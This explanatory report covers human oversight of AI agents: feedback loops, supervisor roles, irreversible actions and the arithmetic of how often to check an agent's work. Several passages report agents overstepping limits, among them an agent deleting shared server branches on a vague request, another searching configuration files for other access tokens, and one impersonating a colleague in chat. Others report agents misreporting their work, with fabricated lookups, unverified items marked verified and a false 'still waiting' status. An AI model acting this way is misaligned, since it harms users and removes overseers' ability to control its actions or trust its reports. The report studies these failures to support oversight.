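# Human Oversight of AI Agents: Short Feedback Loops, Permissions and the Management of AI Workers

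## Agents, loops and the places a person can stand in them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment system, over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that submits the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and enters the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, and then try again. Human oversight means checking, correcting or stopping an agent. An agent's supervisor is the person who can do this while it works, usually the user who set the task.

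Programmers have taken up agents faster than anyone else. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming tools, puts weekly use at work at 90% and daily use at 68% for May to July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Of the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered in late April, 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% in the previous year's survey. The gap probably arises because the two companies reach different people and respondents differ over which products count as agents. It is too wide to be explained by a month or two of growth, and the mix of jobs doesn't explain it either, since the figure for full-stack developers in the Stack Overflow sample is also 59%.

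Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' systems made through the company's public interface. Software engineering accounted for almost half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most measurements of oversight therefore concern coding agents, whose users can read code and whose mistakes a test will often expose. Findings about them may not apply to agents that answer customers or move money.

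### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that message a turn, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

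The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. The harness can therefore prompt a person before executing an action the model has requested.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which the loop went wrong. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a body of code, which programmers keep on their own machines and on a shared server that colleagues can reach. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a text pattern to select the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them.

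At first, the prompt holds little more than those four words from the user. The model issues a command to list the branches, the harness runs it, and the branch names go into the prompt. The model then issues a command to delete every branch that fits its pattern. If the harness runs that command too, the server confirms the deletion, the confirmation goes into the prompt, and the turn ends with a message that the job is done.

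Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and none of them is a malfunction. The problem, according to Anthropic, is that the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only their local branches.

### Two kinds of tight loop

A loop is tight when the agent does little work between an action and the feedback on it. The feedback can come from the agent's environment, such as when a test fails, a compiler prints an error or a page does not load. It can also come from a person who reads what the agent has done and objects. People call both kinds of loop "tight", but the branch case shows why they need to be distinguished. The deletion command worked, so the environment's feedback would have been immediate and entirely favourable. Only the user knew which branches counted as old and whether the request covered the server's copies. When Andrej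 Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues for small steps, he is talking about the loop that includes a person.

Engineers can make the environment's feedback very fast. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. As output grew, the team ran short of people to test it, so the engineers gave the agent the means to test its own work. For each change, the agent could start a private copy of the application, operate it through a browser, take screenshots, and query the logs and timing data. If told to keep start-up under 800 milliseconds, it could work towards that target alone by changing the code, restarting the application and measuring again.

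People also became less involved in the loop over the same months. Human review of proposed changes became optional, other agents took over almost all the reviewing, and single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers slept. Lopopolo defends the arrangement by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo also concedes that this would be irresponsible in a team with low output, and that the agent's independence relies heavily on project-specific tooling. Code quality suffered too, and at one stage the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until it automated that work as well. The defence is reasonable for code that a later change can repair, but it doesn't cover irreversible actions such as deleting a branch.

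Lopopolo is an OpenAI engineer writing about an OpenAI product, so independent figures are useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one software company before and after its chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

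The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so there is no sign of a collapse in quality, although reverts are a coarse measure and can miss slower damage. The study also cannot isolate the effect of faster feedback from tests, because code writing as a whole sped up. But reviewers are clearly under pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Better tests widen this gap because they speed up the agent without helping people read faster.

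A team can resist this tendency. When an agent runs its tests before asking for review, the reviewer has fewer trivial faults to catch and can use the saved time to consider whether the change was wanted, though the OpenAI team used it to produce more.

### Where the supervisor stands

A supervisor can occupy one of four places. The first is approving each action before it runs, which is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the harness shows an approval prompt and holds the command until the user responds. The supervisor can also let the agent run and watch, intervening if needed, review the work when it is finished, or be absent.

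Researchers have drawn up finer scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea remote control. It adopts a newer scale made for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user. The table compares the five roles in that scale, from least to most agent autonomy, with the four positions.

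| Role in Feng and colleagues | What the person does | Position | The branch deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Approves before each action | Waits for a yes |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Watches and can intervene | Runs unless the person steps in |
| Consultant | Gives direction and preferences while the agent leads, and can pause it | Watches and can intervene | Runs unless the agent asks or the person pauses it |
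| Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves some actions, absent for the rest | Waits only if the agent treats it as consequential |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | Watches with one crude control, or absent | Runs unless the person shuts everything down in time |

The fit is loose, and the term "approver" is misleading. An approver hears from the agent only at exceptions and does not approve every action. The agent has more autonomy at this level than at any other except the last. Someone who clicks through a prompt for each command is closer to the operator, though an operator also does the planning. No role is defined by review at the end, because Feng and colleagues classify people by their involvement while the agent is working, and a person in any of the five roles could read the result afterwards.

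Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user, and they separate this from what the agent is able to do. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unattended. Somebody therefore chooses how distant the supervisor's position is, and a stronger model does not by itself make it more distant. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs a single click of approval to earn revenue carries similar risks to one that can earn it alone. A supervisor's position gives that person an opportunity to stop an action, but they may not take it.

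In practice people hold several positions at once. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing afterwards. The first two happen before the agent acts, so they belong to none of the four positions and can be combined with any of them. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, an example of planning together, the agent presents its whole plan, and the user edits and approves it before any of it runs. If the plan had been specific enough to include the line "delete these branches from the server", the user could have objected while the branches still existed.

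People also change their place in the loop. Anthropic found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one at a time and interrupt the agent more often. Still, few people report leaving the loop completely. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval.

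### Outputs, actions and what nobody can undo

A supervisor can check an agent's output or its actions. The output is the finished product, such as a message, a report or a set of edited files. The actions are all the tool calls the agent made along the way, some of which don't show up in the output.

Suppose the branch deletion runs and the user then reviews the result carefully. In its closing message, the agent reports a successful clean-up. The user has no changed lines of code to check, because deleting a branch from the server doesn't alter the project's files on the user's machine. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If it had found one that worked, the user might also have seen nothing wrong, because the finished task might have looked the same as one that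 used only the access the user intended.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats code review and action approval as separate checks. Watching the actions can also miss errors, because the code can be wrong even when every command is harmless.

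A missed action matters more if nobody can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense, and irreversible otherwise. Edits to project files are the standard reversible case, since version control keeps the earlier text. Claude Code's auto mode lets such edits run without a further check because the user can review them later. An email to a customer is irreversible, and so are most payments. When an agent deletes a branch, it can't be sure whether the deletion is reversible. If a colleague still has a copy on a laptop, restoring the branch takes a minute, but if nobody does, the unmerged work is gone. It makes sense to treat an action as irreversible if undoing it depends on luck.

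Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, and that 73% of all calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough because an AI model classified each call in isolation. The low rate is also less reassuring because agents make so many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, which they surely are not, a turn of 250 calls would contain two.

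Even if irreversible actions are rare, a supervisor who reviews the work afterwards is too late to prevent them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, notes that rolling back an agent's work may be impossible once it has taken consequential and irreversible actions. A supervisor who finds a bad file edit at the end loses at most the time it takes to redo the work. Deleting a branch that has no other copy is permanent, so a check has to come before the command runs. Someone who is only watching the screen has about a second to react between the deletion command appearing and finishing.

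## Why short loops help a supervised agent

When people can undo what an agent does, a supervisor could simply wait and read the result at the end. The argument for looking sooner has four premises:

1. Agents err at some rate per step.
2. An error that nobody corrects spoils later steps.
3. A person finds and repairs an error more cheaply soon after it occurs.
4. Automatic tests cannot supply the person's judgement, because they do not know what the user wanted.

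Long unchecked runs are risky because agents make mistakes fairly often and those mistakes spread. A single thorough review at the end is not enough, because late repairs take more work than early ones. A person also needs to check the work, because tests do not fully capture what the user wants.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. A run of n steps is then error-free with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, about 90% of 10-step runs are error-free, but only 37% of 100-step runs and 8% of 250-step runs. If accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, about 90% of 100-step runs are error-free, but only 37% of 1,000-step runs.

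Now suppose that any error ruins the work after it, and that a review always finds the error. If the supervisor reviews the work only after step 100, and the agent starts again whenever the review fails, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. The supervisor could instead add checkpoints, where someone checks the work so far before the agent continues. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the agent repeats only the last ten after a failed review, and it finishes in about 111 steps on average. The supervisor also reads less in total, but has to stop and review about eleven times instead of three. Each interruption takes time, so the shortest interval isn't necessarily the best.

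Real agents have no single error rate. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that agents on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of whole freelance projects, did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Hours of human work are not the same as agent steps, so this doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it does suggest that outside coding, the kind of work matters more than its length.

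### Where errors enter and how far they travel

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs from two public collections. Each run came from a system that divides a task, usually a research question, among several agents. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the step at which the failure surfaced, and any evidence of the fault that appeared before that step.

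In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. If errors were rare and evenly spread, the median would be near the middle, so the opening steps, when an agent interprets the task and makes a plan, seem riskier than the rest. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions that the agent made despite having adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never did.

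The faults also spread. In 74 runs the agents kept the faulty information and reused it. In the larger collection, the median distance from fault to failure was 5.5 steps, or about two-thirds of the run, and the longest was 126 steps.

Wang and colleagues describe an example of this from another public collection. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. A supervisor who checked at almost any point after the agent sent the message could have saved the rest of the run.

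The sample contains only failures, so it shows how an error can ruin a run but not how often that happens. Some of these failures were not purely the agents' fault. In about 16 runs, a content filter crashed the system, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Whether early repair is cheaper

The best-known case for checking early and often comes from Karpathy's 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He describes work with AI as a cycle in which the model generates and the person verifies, and argues that it should run as fast as possible. One way to speed it up is to make verification easier, for instance by showing deleted lines in red and new ones in green, with one keystroke to accept or reject them. The other is to keep the AI "on the leash" by asking for small changes.

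An agent can produce a 1,000-line change almost instantly, but a person still has to check that it works, does the right thing and introduces no security holes. Karpathy therefore works on one small, concrete thing at a time. Precise requests also help, because vague ones tend to fail verification and need another round. For teaching physics, Karpathy would similarly have one program draft a course and another deliver it, rather than asking a chatbot to teach the subject, so that a teacher can check the course in between.

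Karpathy bases this argument on experience and offers no measurements. Wang and colleagues measured how far errors spread, but not how much effort it takes to repair them. Their figures are still relevant, but the evidence they provide is mixed.

Repairing a fault late in a run often means going back to the beginning. In 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent's state to the moment before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have failed the same way again. In those cases someone has to change the plan, which takes a sentence at the start but may mean discarding most of the work at the end.

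However, an early check may come before there is anything to see. When the fault entered, the log already held evidence that could expose it in 32 runs, a third of the total. By the time the failure surfaced, the log held such evidence in 68 runs, nearly three-quarters. Errors that a person can recognise at once, such as a misread request, are probably easier to repair early, but checking immediately gains nothing when only a later result can expose the error.

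### What tests cannot know

No test would have flagged the branch deletion. The Center for AI Safety found a similar weakness in a more elaborate test, an automated judge it built to open each piece of freelance work and decide whether a client would accept it. Its staff tuned the judge on older models until its acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

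In one project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. The 3D model was crude, and the attractive picture came from an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and the Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges are weak at operating such software for the same reasons that AI workers are. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular piece of work is acceptable.

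Tests work much better when someone can write down the whole goal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's latest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every line. The theorem states exactly what the user wants, and the proof checker can reject any faulty step without a person's help.

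Wang and colleagues had Claude assess which controls would have detected each failure and been able to act on it. By Claude's assessment, ordinary tests would have done so for 21% of the failures, and a statement of the task and its limits, fixed before the agents start, for 67%. An independent judge who reads the evidence that the agents left unused would have done so for 74%, the highest share of any control.

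Human review would have reached only 33%, and Claude never rated it the most direct remedy. This is odd because a person reading the same log would have the same evidence as any other judge, so the gap may come from how the protocol defined the two controls. These results are also one model's judgements about runs that involved no people, and the researchers did not rerun any agent with the controls in place. Still, the result for written task statements suggests the premise about tests is too strong. A test checks only what somebody put into it, but users can put in much of what they want if they make the effort at the start.

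### Upwork's experiment

The largest direct test of human feedback to agents comes from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on three models from that year on 322 jobs that clients had posted, paid for and accepted. Upwork publishes the results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index (HAPI).

Upwork chose easy jobs on purpose. Rabinovich (2025), the company's chief technology officer, writes in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that nearly all of them cost under $500 and that such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform. The agents were also basic. They could read text attachments and save files but had no access to the web.

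For each job, an experienced freelancer turned the client's post into 5 to 20 criteria that a reviewer could check quickly, such as a word count or the number of columns in a spreadsheet. The agent made a full attempt, and a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained why. A job counted as complete only if the work passed every criterion labelled critical or important. If it failed, the agent could revise its work using the comments. A round of feedback took the freelancer about 20 minutes on average, according to VentureBeat.

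The table gives the share of jobs that each agent completed alone, followed by the share after one round of feedback.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 39.8% → 51.2% | 19.9% → 32.3% | 19.6% → 33.5% |
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
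| Writing | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Administrative support | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

Expert feedback raised completion rates by 11 to 14 percentage points overall. Upwork's headline figure of "up to 70%" is the relative gain for GPT-5, which started from a low base. Roughly one in five of the failed jobs that got a second attempt passed.

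The differences between fields are less clear than the publicity suggested. VentureBeat reported the most dramatic improvements in writing, translation and marketing, but the gains in writing were 10 to 17 percentage points, about the same as the 10 to 16 in web and software development. The most striking result, Claude's rise from 64% to 93% in data science, reflects four more completed jobs out of 14. Gemini's completion rate on the same 14 jobs did not rise.

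Yi and colleagues also calculate when feedback is worth its cost. If one method costs c₁ and succeeds with probability s₁, and a more expensive one costs c₂ and succeeds with probability s₂, the second is worth using when the job is worth more than (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁). Suppose the expert earns $30 an hour, so that 20 minutes cost $10, and ignore the agent's own running costs. Feedback raises Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, so it is worth the cost on jobs worth more than about $87. For GPT-5, which gains 14 points, the threshold is about $71. On jobs worth less, it would make more sense to accept the failures.

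Upwork sells human work, so the finding that agents need people suits its business. The study's design also favours feedback in two ways. The agents never retried failed jobs without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. They also received feedback only on failed jobs, so bad advice could not turn a success into a failure.

The experiment also tests only part of the four-premise argument. Each agent finished its whole attempt before anyone commented, so the results support giving agents human feedback but don't show that it should be frequent. The agents also received the criteria with the job, so the experts were pointing out where the work missed written requirements. The scoring left out tone and style, where a client's unstated wishes would matter most.

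### What remains of the case for small steps

Agents have improved a great deal since Upwork's experiment. The Remote Labor Index measures agents working alone on 240 freelance projects of 23 kinds. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts more than 6,000 hours of professional labour in these projects, or about 25 hours each. People compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

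When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). These scores are not comparable with Upwork's, because the projects are much larger and are judged against a professional's finished work instead of a checklist. But an agent that can deliver two-fifths of such projects without help doesn't need a person to check every small change.

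Karpathy argued partly that agents go astray on large tasks. That argument is weaker now, but it still applies because most of the projects still fall short. Agents also fall short on office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded agents on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard that the institute sets for its employees.

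Karpathy also argued that a person can read only so much, and better agents make that problem worse. A reviewer who faced 1,000 lines in 2025 may now face a whole day's output. Karpathy expected people to give agents more autonomy as the tools improved, and compared the choice to moving a slider.

The cost of a failed attempt has also fallen, which is a stronger reason to lengthen the loop. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to 24 hours and $150 per project, while the professionals' work was worth almost $600 on average. At those prices, a client might prefer to let the agent finish and discard a poor result instead of spending an afternoon steering the agent. This works if the client can judge the finished product quickly and a failed attempt has no lasting effects. Small steps are still better when faults are hard to see in the final result, as they often are in large code changes,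 or when the agent acts on systems that other people use.

### Self-correction, stalling and bad advice

The compounding calculation assumes that every error stays until a reviewer finds it. In practice, agents often notice their own mistakes when a program fails to start or a test breaks, and then fix them. An agent that errs at 1% of steps but catches nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and about 90% of its 100-step runs end without an uncorrected error. A second agent can also provide a short feedback loop without involving a person. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a critic that examines each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The center reports that this improved results.

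Wang and colleagues found much less self-correction. In 68 of their 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. However, the sample included only failures, so it would have left out most runs in which the agents caught the error in time. The data also date from 2025, before the current models. The study shows that agents can fail to correct themselves even when they have the evidence, but it can't show how often this happens.

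Checking can also stall work. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes an experiment in which a group of agents spent two weeks building a large software product with minimal human involvement. When the system had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before moving on, it slowed down and got stuck in loops. It made progress only after the agents could continue with good-enough code and repair it later.

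Adomaitis gives no figures, and with so little human involvement the validation was presumably automatic. Even so, the result is consistent with a simple calculation. If a share q of attempts passes a checkpoint, the agent needs 1/q attempts on average. When nine in ten attempts pass, the checkpoint adds little work, but when only one in ten passes, the agent has to do the work ten times on average. The stalling is therefore evidence against perfectionism more than against frequent checks. A supervisor can check often and still let minor faults through, provided that someone can repair them later.

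People also give bad corrections. Upwork's design could not detect this, but Wang and colleagues' comparison with human judgement gives some idea of how easily it could happen. The people who built the larger collection had marked the step in each run whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the error at that step in 40 of 88 runs and earlier in 37, usually because the plan or the agents' notes already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. The two labels mark slightly different things, and Claude may be wrong in some cases, but a supervisor who corrects the visible mistake can easily leave its cause in place. Some of the agents did this when they noticed that they were going round in circles. They changed the next action, kept the assumption behind it and ended up in another loop.

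Bad corrections matter more as agents improve. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent's work every ten steps, fixes 80% of the ten-step stretches that contain an error, and spoils 5% of the correct ones with a mistaken correction. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the supervisor fixes nearly 8 stretches in every hundred and spoils between 4 and 5. At 99.9%, the supervisor fixes fewer than one in a hundred and spoils about five.

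## How often a person should check

The right interval between checks therefore depends on how reliable the agent is and how much effort each check takes. A short calculation gives the best interval under three assumptions: every check catches every error, every step is equally risky, and the agent can redo anything that went wrong. None is quite true, and the third is the most seriously wrong.

### Deriving the interval

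Suppose, as in the compounding calculation, that steps fail independently and that the agent redoes any stretch that contains an error. Each step fails with probability e, the supervisor checks after every k steps, and a check takes as much work as c steps.

One attempt at a stretch costs k + c. It is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Dividing the total by the k useful steps gives:

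cost per useful step = (1 + c/k)(1 − e)^(−k)

The first factor accounts for checking and falls as the interval grows, while the second accounts for repeated work and rises. When checking and repeated work each add little, the product is close to 1 + c/k + ek. This is lowest when c/k equals ek, at k = √(c/e), so at the best interval checking and repeated work add about the same amount.

The table compares two agents on an example task of 200 steps, one that makes errors on 1% of steps and one that makes errors on 0.1%. Each check takes as much work as four steps.

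| Steps between checks | Cost per useful step, 1% errors | Cost per useful step, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| 18 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| 61 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 1.15 |
| 200 (only at the end) | 7.61 | 1.25 |

For the first agent, the best interval is 18 steps. Checking every step costs more than three times as much, and checking only at the end costs five times as much. For the second agent, which makes a tenth of the errors, the best interval is 61 steps, only about 3.4 times as long. The choice of interval also matters much less for the second agent. Checking only at the end costs about 10% more than the best schedule, as does keeping the first agent's interval of 18 steps.

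The supervisor doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. A supervisor who thinks the first agent makes errors on 4% of steps would check every 8 steps, and one who thinks the rate is 0.25% would check every 38. Either mistake raises the cost by only about 11%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the same formula as a theorem. Their expected cost for a task of n steps is (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k), which is n times the expression above. They also derive the exact optimum. With β = −ln(1 − e), it is

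k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

This gives 18 steps for the first agent, compared with 20 from the square root. The cost formula is exact only if k divides n. With a check every 18 steps, a 200-step task ends with a stretch of two steps, which raises the average cost from 1.46 to 1.48.

Before AI agents existed, J. W. Young derived a similar square-root rule for how often a computer should save its work in case it fails. Young's interval is √2 times as long as the one for checking an agent, because a failure in that model destroys half an interval's work on average, while an agent's error stays hidden until the next check and the whole interval's work is lost.

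Reading 18 steps takes a person longer than reading one, but the formula assumes every check takes the same time. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time were purely proportional to the number of steps reviewed, the best interval would be a single step, because the total reading would be the same at any interval and waiting would only add repeated work. But a person's check also takes some fixed time, because the supervisor has to stop doing something else and remember what the task was. This interruption, more than the reading, justifies leaving an agent alone for a while. If a check takes the time of four steps, plus half a step for each step reviewed, the best interval falls only from 18 steps to 15.

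### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a chain of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated from separate trial runs that the model made errors at 4.9% of steps, and they fixed their predictions before the test.

A program did the checking and never made a mistake. The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps. They predicted that, of the intervals they tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would give the lowest total, and it did. When a check counted as one step, they predicted a total of 24.4 steps for checking every four steps and measured 24.2.

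They then compared several methods on 100 new chains, including no checks, votes among repeated answers, and a fallible check at every step. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose to check every four steps. This was the cheapest method that met the target of at most 10% failures, and it failed on one chain.

No person took part in the test, and few supervisors have a program that can already supply the correct answer, as this one did. But the predicted intervals were right even though the test broke the assumption that every step is equally risky, since the model's error rate varied sharply with the numbers it was given. A related result explains why this can happen. If the chance of an error always stays between a lower and an upper limit, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the expected cost stays between the costs for those two limits. For example, with a check every 18 steps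 and a cost of four per check, an agent whose error rate varies between 0.5% and 2% has an expected cost between 1.34 and 1.76 per useful step.

### Counting the user's time

When an agent gets one step wrong, people usually keep the work that came before it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same four stages. They first confirmed whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the log from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

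The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let V(i) be the expected time still to come if every later check is in the best place. The expected time is then

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) · V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) · [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

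and V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks j. The user always pays for the confirmation. If there was no error, the user goes on from step j. If the first error was at step m, the user reads every step up to m, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. The last term is V(m − 1) because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong again, so the user can still rely only on the steps before m. Since V is zero after the last step, a program can start there and work backwards to find the best schedule.

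Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, reading one step in a diagnosis and redoing one step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time spent explaining corrections, because every error needs a correction wherever the checks are placed.

The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. An early check is worthwhile because the two risky steps come first, and the three safer steps can run together. If step 2 is wrong, the agent restarts from there and the next check comes after step 3. By the recursion, this plan takes an expected 7.5 units of time, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

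### The experiment with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps.

Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred having these checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted the task. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total but 38% less on each one, because they had only the latest steps to consider.

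Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This is a reason to check more often near the start, especially as Wang and colleagues found that the median fault in their failed runs occurred 18% of the way through.

Participants watched simulated agents, shown as prepared screens on a fixed timer, with errors copied from real agents' failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. This let the researchers vary only the timing of the checks, but it probably made those checks look better than they would be in ordinary use. Every run in the main comparison, which covers 144 pairs, apparently contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and in those an extra check only adds time.

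Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked. Waiting took up 78% of their time, and the model counts all of it as lost time. A supervisor who answers email while waiting loses less when the agent has to redo work, but more from being interrupted. In the study's simulations, both changes lengthen the best interval between checks.

Other simulations varied the agent's reliability. On a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right. A comparison with checks at random steps showed that the number of checks mattered a great deal. Once the number was right, careful placement saved only a little time, although every step within a task was equally risky in these runs. For an agent with no obvious weak point, a rough rule such as "three checks in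 this task" seems good enough.

People may not choose a good number of checks by themselves. Participants thought shopping was trivial and needed few checks, but the shopping agent was the least reliable of the three.

### Checks that miss errors

In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. The other three involved the cooking game, where participants noticed that something had gone wrong but not where it began, because they expected the agent to fix it later.

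Checking every step still leaves many faulty results if the supervisor overlooks one error in eight. With an agent that errs at 1% of steps, a formula from Zhao and colleagues implies that 22% of 200-step runs would end with an undetected error. A second reviewer who overlooked errors independently of the first would cut this to 3%. Such independence is hard to achieve, though, because two people reading the same misleading log may both believe it. When Zhao and colleagues used an AI model as the checker, its mistakes also depended on which answer it was checking.

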